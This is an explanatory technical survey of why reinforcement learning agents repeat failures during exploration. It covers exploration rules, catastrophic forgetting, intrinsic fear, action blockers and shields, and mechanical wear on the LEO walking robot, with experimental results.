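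Some agents started with no experience, while others first trained in a simulation that differed from the one used for the test. The table gives the reduction in falls compared with an epsilon-greedy agent that had the same preparation.

| Rule | Without pre-training | After pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | about 20 per cent | up to about 80 per cent |
| Threshold | 7 per cent | up to 50 per cent |

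Neither rule slowed learning. Softmax was easier to set up, because temperatures from 0.5 to 4 all gave similar results, while the threshold rule worked best near one value. Without pre-training, a threshold of 50 has no effect at first, because every Q-value starts between 0 and 0.1. By the time the agent has learned which actions are good, many of its falls have already happened. That may explain why both rules helped much more after pre-training, when the agent already had useful Q-values.

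The larger reductions came from pre-training in simulators with unrealistically large errors, such as one whose motors had half the correct damping. With errors of a realistic size, the threshold rule made no measurable difference. The number of falls also depended heavily on other design choices. In later experiments, van Diepen used a larger penalty for falling and tuned the step size and the way the agent stored its values. Sarsa with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration then fell only about 80 times without pre-training.

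### Optimistic exploration and R-max

An agent can also explore without random actions if its Q-values start too high. It takes the action with the highest value, lowers that value when the result is worse than estimated, and switches to other actions until it finds one that matches its estimate. In the cliff task every reward is negative, so starting values of zero are too high. A Q-learning agent with ε at zero and a step size of 0.5 would step off the cliff at most 11 times, once for each move that leads over it. After one fall, the value of that move is −50 or lower, and some other move from the same square always has a higher value. An epsilon-greedy agent on the edge path reaches 11 falls in about 35 episodes and keeps falling after that.

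The agent stops so soon because the cliff always gives the same result. When results are random, one trial is not enough to judge an action, and an optimistic agent may need many more.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies optimism to a model-based agent. The agent starts with a model in which every action gives the highest possible reward, *Rmax*, and leads to an imaginary state where the agent receives *Rmax* at every step. The agent plans the best course of action under this model, follows it for a number of steps, and records what happens. Once it has taken an action in a state *K₁* times, it marks that action as known in that state and replaces the optimistic assumption with the recorded results.

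This agent can repeat a harmful action because it records the action's reward on the first try but doesn't correct its model of where the action leads until the *K₁*-th try. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent plans ten steps ahead. If an action gives a reward of 0 and ends in a fall, the model still predicts a reward of 1 on each of the next nine steps, for a total of 9. A known, safe routine that gives 0.5 per step totals only 5, so the agent repeats the action that led to the fall unless an untested action has a higher predicted total.

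Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-max earns close to the best possible average reward, with high probability, after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the task. Their proof uses

$$K_1 = \max\left( \left\lceil \left(\frac{4NTR_{max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3 \right\rceil,\ \left\lceil -6 \ln^3\left(\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right) \right\rceil \right) + 1$$

*N* is the number of states, *k* is the number of actions in each, and *T* is the number of steps a good policy needs to come close to its long-run average reward. ε is the error the designer will accept in the average reward, unrelated here to random actions, and δ (delta) is the failure probability the designer will accept. With 10 states, a *T* of 10, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the first term is 4,000 cubed, or 64 billion tries of each action in each state. A designer can choose a much smaller *K₁* but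 loses this guarantee. With *K₁* at 5, R-max could still step off the cliff up to 55 times.

Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that, without prior knowledge, an agent can't tell that an action is good until it has tried the other actions in that state and compared the results, so it must be able to return to the state many times.

This requirement limits the guarantee's value for tasks with traps. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If a task includes a trap that gives zero reward forever, every policy scores zero by that measure, so an agent stuck in the trap still satisfies the guarantee. They consider their results interesting mainly for ergodic tasks, which have no traps.

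### What the convergence proof requires

Q-learning has a guarantee of its own, which also depends on repeated trials. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the agent's Q-values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent stores its values in a table, and that the step sizes for each state and action satisfy

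$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

where *αᵢ* is the step size on the *i*-th try. The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to overcome any error in the starting values. The second makes them shrink fast enough for good and bad luck to average out. A step size of 1/*i* satisfies both conditions, but a constant step size of 0.1 does not satisfy the second.

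Taken literally, the proof requires the agent to fail endlessly, because the actions it must keep trying include ones that lead to failure. Watkins and Dayan add that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee finding the best policy under weaker conditions. After any finite number of tries, a good action may have looked bad by chance.

Real training always stops after a finite number of steps, so it never meets the condition. But an agent can act well long before its Q-values are exact, since it only needs to rank the best action first. Singh and colleagues list successful systems that always took the action with the highest estimated value and did no deliberate exploration, including a world-class backgammon program and systems for controlling lifts and scheduling space shuttle work. These systems performed very well, although the proof did not guarantee that they would find the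 best policy.

A trial also doesn't have to start in the state where the previous one ended, so designers can choose where the agent starts. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when the agent doesn't store its values in a table.

An agent can try an action infinitely often and still try it rarely. Singh and colleagues describe exploration rules under which the agent becomes greedy in the long run but never stops trying any action. One of them is epsilon-greedy with ε equal to *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited the state and *c* is a number between 0 and 1. Sarsa also converges to the best policy under this rule. The table shows how often, on average, an agent with four actions would take one known-bad action through random steps.

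| Exploration rate on the *n*-th visit | After 1,000 visits | After 1,000,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 1/√*n* | 15 | 500 |
| 0.5/*n* | 0.9 | 1.8 |

All three rates meet the requirement that the agent keep trying every action forever, provided it keeps returning to the state. But over a million visits, the fixed rate causes nearly 14,000 times as many failures as the rate that shrinks fastest. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared the first two rates on the cliff task and found that every algorithm it tested earned more reward with the shrinking rate.

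Singh and colleagues note that agents with a fixed exploration rate keep their ability to adapt when the environment changes, while agents with a shrinking rate adapt more slowly. If a dangerous action becomes safe after a million visits, an agent exploring at a rate of 0.5/*n* will take a very long time to learn this.

### When a bad result deserves a second try

Agents that avoid whatever has gone badly can make a lasting mistake even in an unchanging environment. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

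The effect arises because an agent that overestimates an option chooses it again and discovers the error, while an agent that underestimates an option avoids it and learns nothing more about it. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a poor meal, even if the meal was worse than the restaurant's usual standard.

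An agent can underestimate an option even if it doesn't avoid it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that tries an option twice. The true average payoff is zero. If the first two results are good on average, the learner tries the option ten more times, and if they are bad, it tries only once more. On average, ten new results bring a first average of +1 down to about +0.17, while one new result brings a first average of −1 up only to −0.67. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, learners' final estimates average −0.14, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with an estimate below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the final estimates average −0.71, so the bias is larger for options with more variable payoffs.

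Denrell proves that the same bias affects a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, as Q-learning does with a constant step size. Any rule that makes an agent try options that look bad less often, including softmax, can therefore leave it too pessimistic about them. The bias disappears only as the number of samples grows.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Denrell cites good experimental support for the effect in individuals. But Biele, Erev and Ert found in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. The payoffs in their tasks changed over time, which may have given participants a reason to keep checking them.

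A greedy agent may permanently abandon an action that earns 0.8 on average because the first try happened to fail. Epsilon-greedy exploration protects against this mistake. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent tries the abandoned action again after about 20 visits to the state on average and will probably discover its error. But the same rule also makes an agent step off a cliff that it has already fallen from many times.

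Denrell and March acknowledge that learning more slowly or less precisely makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. Denrell adds that sampling an option a fixed number of times makes no sense when the first trials show that it gives much lower rewards than the others. Van Diepen found that a high step size worked best for learning about penalties, and suggests that an unfairly negative view of a state may be better than learning about it more cautiously.

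Whether an agent should try again depends largely on how bad another failure would be. Suppose it has failed once on a shortcut. There is a 10 per cent chance that it was unlucky and the shortcut is safe from now on, which would save 1 point on each of the next 1,000 trips, and a 90 per cent chance that the shortcut always ends in failure. If one more try would settle the question, that try gains 100 points on average and loses 0.9 times the penalty for failing, so it is worth making only if the penalty is less than about 111 points. A robot might reasonably try again if a fall would only lose it ten seconds, but not if it could break a leg.

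An agent with no prior knowledge doesn't know how likely it is that the first failure was bad luck, and if the next failure could be worse than the last, it doesn't know how much damage to expect either. When epsilon-greedy explores, it picks every action at the same rate, regardless of either factor. Softmax retries an action less often when its recorded penalty is larger, which helps if the penalty reflects the real damage. If failure destroys the agent, there are no later trips that could benefit from a second try.

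## How neural networks spread the lesson of a failure and later lose it

When an agent stores its Q-values in a table, each fall changes the value of one action in one state. A walking robot can't learn this way, because its joint angles vary continuously and it almost never returns to exactly the same state. It has to estimate the values of new states from those of similar ones, which researchers call generalization. After one fall, the robot can avoid many states it has never entered. But what it later learns in safe states can also change its estimates for dangerous ones, which can undo what it learned from the fall.

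### How far one failure spreads

Tile coding is simpler than a neural network and makes the effect easy to follow. Several overlapping grids, each shifted slightly from the others, cover the range of possible states. For each action, the agent keeps a number for every grid cell, or tile. The Q-value of an action is the sum of its numbers for the tiles that contain the current state, one tile from each grid.

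Suppose there are four grids, and a fall lowers the Q-value of a long stride from 0 to −1. The update divides the change equally, so each of the four tiles goes from 0 to −0.25. A slightly different state that shares three of those tiles now has a Q-value of −0.75 for a long stride, although the robot has never tried one there. The robot may therefore avoid a second fall if the stride is dangerous in that state too, or miss a good option if it is safe.

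Van Diepen found that smaller tiles gave better balance on the simulated pole and cart by the end of training. But for two of the three measurements, the speed of the cart and the speed at which the pole turned, smaller tiles also led to more falls during training.

Van Diepen's Sarsa2Q agent keeps two sets of Q-values, one with small tiles for positive rewards and one with larger tiles for penalties. Balancing the pole takes precise estimates because only a narrow range of positions earns the reward, but a rough estimate may be enough to avoid a fall. The agent updates each set with the Sarsa rule and chooses actions by the sum of the two values. The table compares this agent with ordinary Sarsa, averaged over 80 runs.

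| Width of the penalty tiles, compared with the reward tiles | Falls during learning, compared with ordinary Sarsa |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 211 per cent more |
| 5 times | 23 per cent more |
| 3.3 times | 12 per cent fewer |
| 1.4 to 2.5 times | 18 to 22 per cent fewer |
| 1.1 to 1.25 times | 8 per cent fewer, possibly by chance |

Ordinary Sarsa did best with tiles that each covered about 12 degrees of the pole's angle. When tiles are ten times as wide, an upright pole can share a tile with one lying flat, so a penalty for falling also lowers the estimated value of balancing. The agent with these wider tiles fell about three times as often as ordinary Sarsa.

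The benefit also depended on other settings. Van Diepen raised the penalty from 100 to 400 to get clear results. Once both agents used a better step size, Sarsa2Q reduced falls by only about 10 per cent. Van Diepen had no rule for choosing the width of the penalty tiles beforehand, but expects the method to work best when failure states lie close together. If they are scattered evenly, wide tiles lower the value of every area by about the same amount, which doesn't help the agent choose between them.

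A neural network generalizes without tiles. It computes Q-values using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to move the Q-values toward those given by a rule such as Q-learning. Because most weights affect the values of many states, one failure can change the values of states that have little in common with the one where it happened. Designers have no setting like tile width to limit how far this effect spreads.

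### How an agent forgets a failure

In the example with four grids, if the long stride is safe in the neighbouring state and earns 1 there, repeating it raises its Q-value in that state from −0.75 to 1. This adds about 0.44 to the value of each of the four tiles. Three of those tiles also cover the state where the robot fell, so the stride's Q-value there rises from −1 to about 0.31. The stride looks like a good choice there again, although the robot has not been back.

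Another fall would correct the estimate, but an agent that avoids falling gets no correction. Catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989, happens when a neural network loses what it learned from earlier cases once its training data no longer contain them. Lipton and colleagues explain how this affects a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that uses a neural network in place of a table.

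At first the agent fails often, so its replay memory fills with failures and the network learns low values for the states that lead to them. The agent then avoids those states, so nearly all its new experience is safe. New experience gradually replaces the old until the memory holds no failures. Training continues to change the weights to fit the safe states, but nothing keeps the values of the dangerous states low. Eventually a dangerous action has the highest Q-value again, and the agent fails. The new failures enter the memory and the cycle repeats.

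A larger penalty doesn't break this cycle, because it has no effect on training once the failures have left the memory. A larger memory only delays the problem. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times in its first million steps and then stops failing. If it stores only the latest million steps, the last failure disappears within another million. If it stores everything, then after 100 million steps only one stored step in 100,000 is a failure. With random batches of 32 steps, about one batch in 3,000 would then contain a failure.

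Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate forgetting. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. The player starts between 0.25 and 0.75 and on each turn moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward on each turn equals the position, so the player earns more near the top, but going past either edge ends in a fall. The best policy is to go left above a certain height and right below it.

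The DQN quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with further training it began to move right in every state. This takes a player that starts in the middle over the edge after about 50 turns. Lipton and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which rises all the way to the edge.

A similar problem occurred when a DQN had to balance a pole on a cart. The pole could fall to either side, and the cart could run off either side of the screen. A perfect policy never fails at this task, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

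### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. When the agent fails, it copies the last few states before the failure into a danger buffer, and the number of states it copies is called the fear radius. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers and learns to estimate the probability *F(s)* that state *s* will lead to a failure within the fear radius. Failures are rare enough for the agent to keep every danger state permanently.

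The agent uses this estimate to change the value toward which it trains each Q-value:

$$y_t = R_{t+1} + \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - \lambda F(S_{t+1})$$

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and the formula leaves out the discount factor. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per turn, so entering a state with a fear of 0.5 lowered the target by 20, at least as much as the player could earn in 20 turns. The agent subtracts this penalty whenever it trains on a step into a state that the fear model rates as dangerous, even if its ordinary replay memory no longer contains any failures.

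The penalty has to begin early enough for the agent to change course. A fear radius of 5 was enough in Adventure Seeker. With the pole and cart, some agents trained with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead. They also introduced the penalty gradually, which made training more stable.

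An agent that fears too much could miss good policies, so Lipton and colleagues calculated how much reward it could lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\eta(\tilde{\pi}) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

In this formula, η is the average reward, *π\** is the best policy without the fear penalty, and π̃ is the best policy with it. The probability that *π\** is in a danger state is at most ε. The formula holds because *π\** would lose at most λε to fear penalties, π̃ scores at least as well as *π\** when the penalties count, and removing them can't lower the score of π̃.

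If the best policy spends 1 per cent of its time in danger states, an agent with a fear factor of 0.5 loses at most 0.005 of reward per step. With a fear factor of 40, the bound rises to 0.4, a large share of the maximum reward of 1. The bound applies when the fear model is accurate. A second theorem shows that the loss from the model's errors shrinks as the model gets more data, but neither result limits the number of failures.

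In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents with intrinsic fear also did far better than the ordinary DQN in the pole and cart task. Lipton and colleagues then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a failure. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and failed less often than the ordinary DQN. In *Freeway*, it learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN earned nothing in the time allowed. In *Seaquest*, it earned more reward but lost lives at about the same rate as the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted more failures in return for higher rewards.

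They also tried the simpler remedy of training the ordinary DQN more often on stored failures. This did not improve its performance, and they concluded that the agent also needs to learn about the states leading up to a failure. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) had more success with a related method in agents that had to avoid a predator. A buffer in which half the experiences were negative gave the best results, while standard prioritized replay sped up learning but barely changed the agents' behavior.

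Intrinsic fear requires little prior knowledge. The agent must recognise a failure after it happens, and the designers must choose a suitable radius and fear factor. But the danger buffer is empty until the first failure, so the method mainly prevents repeated failures.

*SAC-Loco* (2025), a method for four-legged robots, stores the 150 steps before each failure and trains a network to predict which of those states the robot can recover from. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits a driving agent's average fear but allows some on individual steps. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) penalizes states that resemble unsafe ones from the agent's previous round of training. It stores only those unsafe states, so it may do less to prevent the agent from forgetting older failures.

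### Why a large penalty did not stop failures in Pong

Saunders and colleagues tested whether forgetting also explained why their Atari agents kept failing. In their version of Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a failure, though it is harmless in the ordinary game. At the start of training, a person blocked every such move, and the agent received a penalty for attempting it.

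In one experiment, the blocking then stopped but the penalty remained. The penalty exceeded the highest total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so no later reward could make a failure worthwhile. The agent still occasionally entered the forbidden zone.

Random actions could have caused these failures, since the agent sampled each action from its policy's probabilities. To separate the effect of randomness from forgetting, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent attempted forbidden moves while blocking was still in place. They compared sampling with always taking the most probable action, and ran both versions with learning on and off. The table shows attempted failures per episode.

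| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, removing its random choices made it attempt more forbidden moves, perhaps because an agent that always takes the most probable action will repeat a forbidden move for as long as its policy ranks that move first. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both versions, which is strong evidence of forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent as training continued.

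Designers could therefore stop training once an agent behaves well, but the agent could then no longer improve or adapt. They would also have to choose the moment carefully, because if a forbidden move was still likely when training stopped, it would stay likely.

Saunders and colleagues' solution was to keep blocking the agent's dangerous actions throughout training. For about four hours, a person watched the agent, stopped each dangerous action before it took effect, and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block any action that looked even slightly suspicious, because missing a dangerous action was worse than blocking a safe one.

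The blocker then took over from the person for the rest of training. It checked every action, so it could stop any failure it recognised, even if the agent had forgotten to avoid it. It prevented every failure in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where failures were more varied, the blocker greatly reduced deaths but could not prevent them all.

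The method depends on a person seeing enough attempted failures, and the time this takes is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for each observation, *ρ* (rho) is the number of observations for each attempted failure, and *N* is the number of attempted failures needed to train the blocker. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted failure, and the blocker needed 120 of them. That adds up to a little over four hours.

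Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, attempted failures fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If they had been that rare from the start, the same training would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch for falls from ledges in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

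### A permanent list of forbidden actions

A list of past mistakes prevents forgetting without a person or a second network. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) had an agent record each catastrophic action and the state where it took it. The agent can never take a listed action in that state again, whatever its policy network learns later. It chooses among the remaining actions in proportion to the probabilities its policy gives them, and it uses a default policy if every action in a state is on the list.

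In the cliff-walking task, such an agent would fall at most 11 times, the same limit as for an optimistic Q-learning agent. But here the limit holds even if the agent explores at random, because the list also applies to random actions.

Shperberg and colleagues added the list to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly, to make ShieldPPO. They tested it in a grid where the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping in lava. Most episodes have no lava, but when it appears, it can cover many combinations of squares. The agent receives a code for the arrangement instead of seeing the lava, which prevents it from generalizing between arrangements.

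ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably found the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stand still, probably because its repeated mistakes made moving seem worse than standing still. Only one method, tested at two settings, made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, and it did so by hardly moving.

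Agents can also share a list. When ten agents shared one, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists and made fewer mistakes as a group. In another test, an agent had to learn to reach three different goals. ShieldPPO could use the same list for all three and learned the best policy after about 30,000 steps on average, while the other methods all learned to stand still.

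For the list to work, the states must be distinct enough for the agent to recognise when it has returned to one, the list must fit in memory, and the agent must know which action was the mistake. A real robot rarely meets the first condition, because it almost never enters exactly the same state twice. Shperberg and colleagues note that a neural network trained on the list could recognise similar mistakes. But the network could block safe actions or let the agent repeat a mistake, so they suggest combining it with an exact list.

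The third assumption matters most when failures are delayed. In the five-state corridor, an agent that knew entering was the mistake would fail only once. An agent that listed only the last action before each failure would eventually forbid all four actions in state 5, but its list would not stop it from entering the corridor. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator or human experts could find the decisive action, as investigators do after aviation accidents, but the agent would then be relying on a form of prior knowledge.

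### Learning fear from examples

Intrinsic fear and the list of forbidden actions both need failures before they can work. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to make an agent fear danger before it explored. They were inspired by how children learn from a parent's warning. In their test, the agent has to reach a goal along a simulated pavement, and the episode ends if it steps into the street. Stepping into the street carries no penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no direct sign that it is bad.

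The researchers prepared 38 examples of approaching the street within three actions and 38 of moving in other directions, then trained a network with a memory to tell them apart. While the agent explored, this network compared the agent's last few views with the stored examples and subtracted a reward if they resembled an approach to the street closely enough to pass a threshold. PPO then trained the policy on the combined rewards.

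Episodes could last up to 150 steps and averaged about 115 with ordinary PPO, 129 with a low threshold, 135 with a middle one and 108 with a high one. The agents rarely reached the goal at any setting, so the episodes that ended early must mostly have ended in the street. The longer averages therefore suggest that fear helped the agent stay out of the street somewhat longer at the low and middle thresholds, but not at the high one.

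The average task reward was at most 0.001, while an earlier method that started from a known good policy had reached 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the missed goals partly to PPO's weak exploration.

An earlier version, which judged danger from a single image, did worse than an agent with no fear. Its episodes lasted only about 61 steps on average. The agent received a small penalty almost constantly, so it could reduce its total penalty by stepping into the street, which ended the episode early.

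With this method, an agent can learn that a state is dangerous without first failing itself. But someone has to know where the danger is and prepare the examples, and in this experiment the agent did not learn a useful policy from them.

### Forgetting in recent agents

Agents in studies from 2025 and 2026 still forget, especially when their task changes. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning a series of tasks as a major unsolved problem in machine learning.

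*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four simulated parking tasks, with 500,000 steps on each. After the first switch, from perpendicular to diagonal parking, agents using the algorithms PPO and Drama got worse at perpendicular parking. An agent using soft actor-critic kept its skill at first, but began to forget once its replay memory was full and new experience replaced the old, as Lipton and colleagues described for the DQN.

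Agents can also lose safe behaviour even when the safety rule stays the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks in which it had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. One agent used constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that limits expected harm.

When an agent's task changed from operating a tap to pressing a button, its safety violations rose sharply. They rose again when it later returned to the button task. Unfamiliar movements might explain the first rise, but the second suggests that the agent had forgotten how to do the task safely.

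Coursey and colleagues then tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, and combined it with a penalty for violations. This agent avoided the sudden rises but completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO.

How much an agent forgets varies with the method and the task. On a simulated running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg, the safety method CPO lost about 59 per cent of its earlier improvement by the time it returned to a task. Two other safety methods lost 24 and 28 per cent, about the same as ordinary PPO. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that CPO forgot 47 per cent of what it had learned with one undamaged robot but 15 per cent with another.

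Even a little forgetting can cause a failure. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained them on a lake with the holes in different places. Back on the first lake after ordinary retraining, the agents still chose safely in 88 per cent of the states where a wrong move could lead to a hole. But only 10 per cent of their routes were safe, because one wrong move is enough to make a route unsafe. With elastic weight consolidation instead of ordinary retraining, 60 per cent of the routes were safe.

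SafeAdapt kept every route safe. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each weight such that the policy is certain to choose safe actions on the first lake if every weight stays within its range. After every update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. The agents still learned to cross the second lake as well as the others did. However, the method requires a finite set of states and a complete record of which actions are unsafe, so it can preserve safe behavior an agent has already learned but can't help the agent discover hazards.

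Language models trained with reinforcement learning also forget, though perhaps less than models trained by other methods. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than training it to imitate correct answers did. Developers often try to limit how much training changes a model's behaviour, but they usually measure the change only on material from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies models that learn several tasks in succession, argues that this prevents forgetting only if the new material is similar enough to the old.

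Most of these experiments changed the task, which makes forgetting more likely than in Adventure Seeker or Pong, where the task stayed the same. Researchers still guard against forgetting within a single task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a method that stores unsafe experience in a separate buffer, because failures become rare as the policy improves and the network that predicts danger might otherwise forget them. This explains the design but does not show how much the network forgets.

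A network can also lack the data to estimate danger. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a robot whose stored experience comes only from a safe policy, which may never grasp a bag. The network that rates the robot's actions then has little data for estimating whether the robot can safely drag the bag across a table.

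## What repeated failures do to robots

A fall can break a part of a real robot, and someone then has to find and repair the fault. Exploration also wears robots out when they don't fall, because it makes their motors change direction suddenly and often. Protecting a robot from wear can make it fall more often, as researchers at Delft University of Technology found with LEO, the two-legged robot that prompted van Diepen's work on falls.

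### Five minutes of learning to walk

*Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (Schuitema, 2012) describes how the team prepared the robot LEO for trial and error. LEO is about 50 cm tall and weighs 1.7 kg, which keeps impacts small, and foam pads protect its body. A boom at the hips stops it from tipping sideways, supplies power and makes it walk in circles. It can still fall forwards or backwards, so it has an arm for pushing itself up. In simulations, a similar robot had needed about 20 hours or more and hundreds of falls to learn to walk, so Schuitema wanted LEO to last for days.

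In early tests of the robot LEO, the aluminium brackets that came with the motors broke several times. At each impact, the heavy cooler on the processor bent the circuit board, which eventually loosened its contacts. The team strengthened both and then tested LEO with a fixed walking program that did no learning. LEO took more than 43,000 steps in about eight hours. It went down 30 times, mostly on purpose so that its motors could cool. By the end, an ankle sensor and a foot sensor had failed, and the hip gearboxes were severely damaged.

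When LEO had to learn to walk, it lasted only about five minutes. The gearboxes were the weakest part, especially those in the hips. The team put elastic couplings between the motors and the limbs to soften the shocks, and with softer couplings in the hips, LEO typically lasted about 30 minutes. But because the sensors measured the angle of the motor rather than the limb, the couplings gave the agent less accurate information about its own state. Stronger motors would have made the robot heavier and its falls harder.

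Learning to walk takes much longer than 30 minutes. In simulation, LEO needed about three hours on a level floor. When Schuitema added the robot's control delay and the laboratory's uneven floor to the simulation, LEO needed about six hours and fell roughly twice as many times. The bumps were only a few millimetres high, but they mattered because the team had given LEO short legs to soften its falls.

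Schuitema estimated that LEO would fall at least 5,000 times before it learned to walk, and judged that the robot could not survive this. If LEO took 5 to 10 seconds to get up after each fall, as the Go1 did, 5,000 falls would also add 7 to 14 hours.

The team therefore gave the agent prior knowledge by having the fixed program control LEO for about five minutes while the agent learned the values of the program's actions and some random actions. The agent then took over and learned for 4.5 hours. It walked worse at first, then about as well as the program and occasionally better. LEO still broke about every 30 minutes, and the team ran the experiment only once because of the parts and repair time it required.

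Schuitema also tried having LEO learn penalties separately from positive rewards and less precisely, an idea that van Diepen also tested on a pole and cart. In simulation, LEO fell 47 per cent less often before reaching 63 per cent of its final performance. If the same reduction applied to all 5,000 falls, more than 2,600 would remain.

### Wear without a fall

In another of Schuitema's experiments, the team fixed LEO's torso to a stand, which kept it from falling, and had one leg learn to place its foot on a step. The leg learned this from scratch in about 15 minutes, but the hip gearbox still broke a few times. Some of the damage may have come from the foot hitting the step.

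*Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) explains how movement alone can break a gear. The teeth in the gearboxes of the robot LEO have about half a degree of play between them, known as backlash. When the motor's force changes direction, the motor turns freely across this gap until the teeth strike each other. Each strike weakens the metal slightly, and eventually a tooth breaks. An untrained agent makes 30 decisions a second and can reverse the force at almost any of them.

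Meijdam estimates the accumulated wear, or fatigue, of a gear with 45 teeth as

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{1}{45\,N_i}$$

where *p* is the number of strikes and *Nᵢ* is the number of strikes of that strength that one tooth can withstand. The gear should fail when *J* reaches 1. If a tooth can withstand 1,000 strikes of a given strength, for example, the whole gear should last for 45,000. Strong strikes do far more harm than weak ones. With Meijdam's values for aluminium, doubling the stress on a tooth reduces the number of strikes it can withstand by a factor of about 14.

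To test the estimate, Meijdam attached a weighted arm with about the same inertia as LEO's bent leg to one of LEO's motors, and changed the voltage at random 20 times a second. The model predicted that the gearbox would last about five minutes. Three gearboxes lasted between 3.1 and 3.7 hours, about 40 times as long. Meijdam then limited each change in voltage to a third of the maximum, and two more gearboxes ran for over 17 hours before the tests ended.

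*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) cites Meijdam's thesis when it attributes LEO's five-minute lifetime to large and rapid changes in motor force. But Meijdam concluded from the bench test that random movement contributed little to the short lifetime. The test used a higher voltage than LEO and a stiffer connection to the limb, both of which should have worn out the gears sooner. Falls and footsteps, which the test left out, may therefore cause most of the damage. Meijdam also acknowledges that the test may not have reproduced the conditions of learning from scratch.

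### Why protecting the gears increased falls

Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing actions on a simulated LEO, using Sarsa with eligibility traces. They used a simulator because the experiments would have kept damaging the real robot. They ran each method 50 times, for more than eight simulated hours per run. The table gives averages for seven of the methods, with fatigue shown as the number of gears the robot would have worn out under Meijdam's model. Three of the methods use time-correlated noise, which changes slowly and so pushes a joint in the same direction for many decisions in a row.

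| How the agent chose actions | Gear replacements | Falls | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best-looking action | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Epsilon-greedy, with ε at 0.05 | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Best-looking action, with time-correlated noise on 5 per cent of steps | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Best-looking action, with time-correlated noise on every step | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
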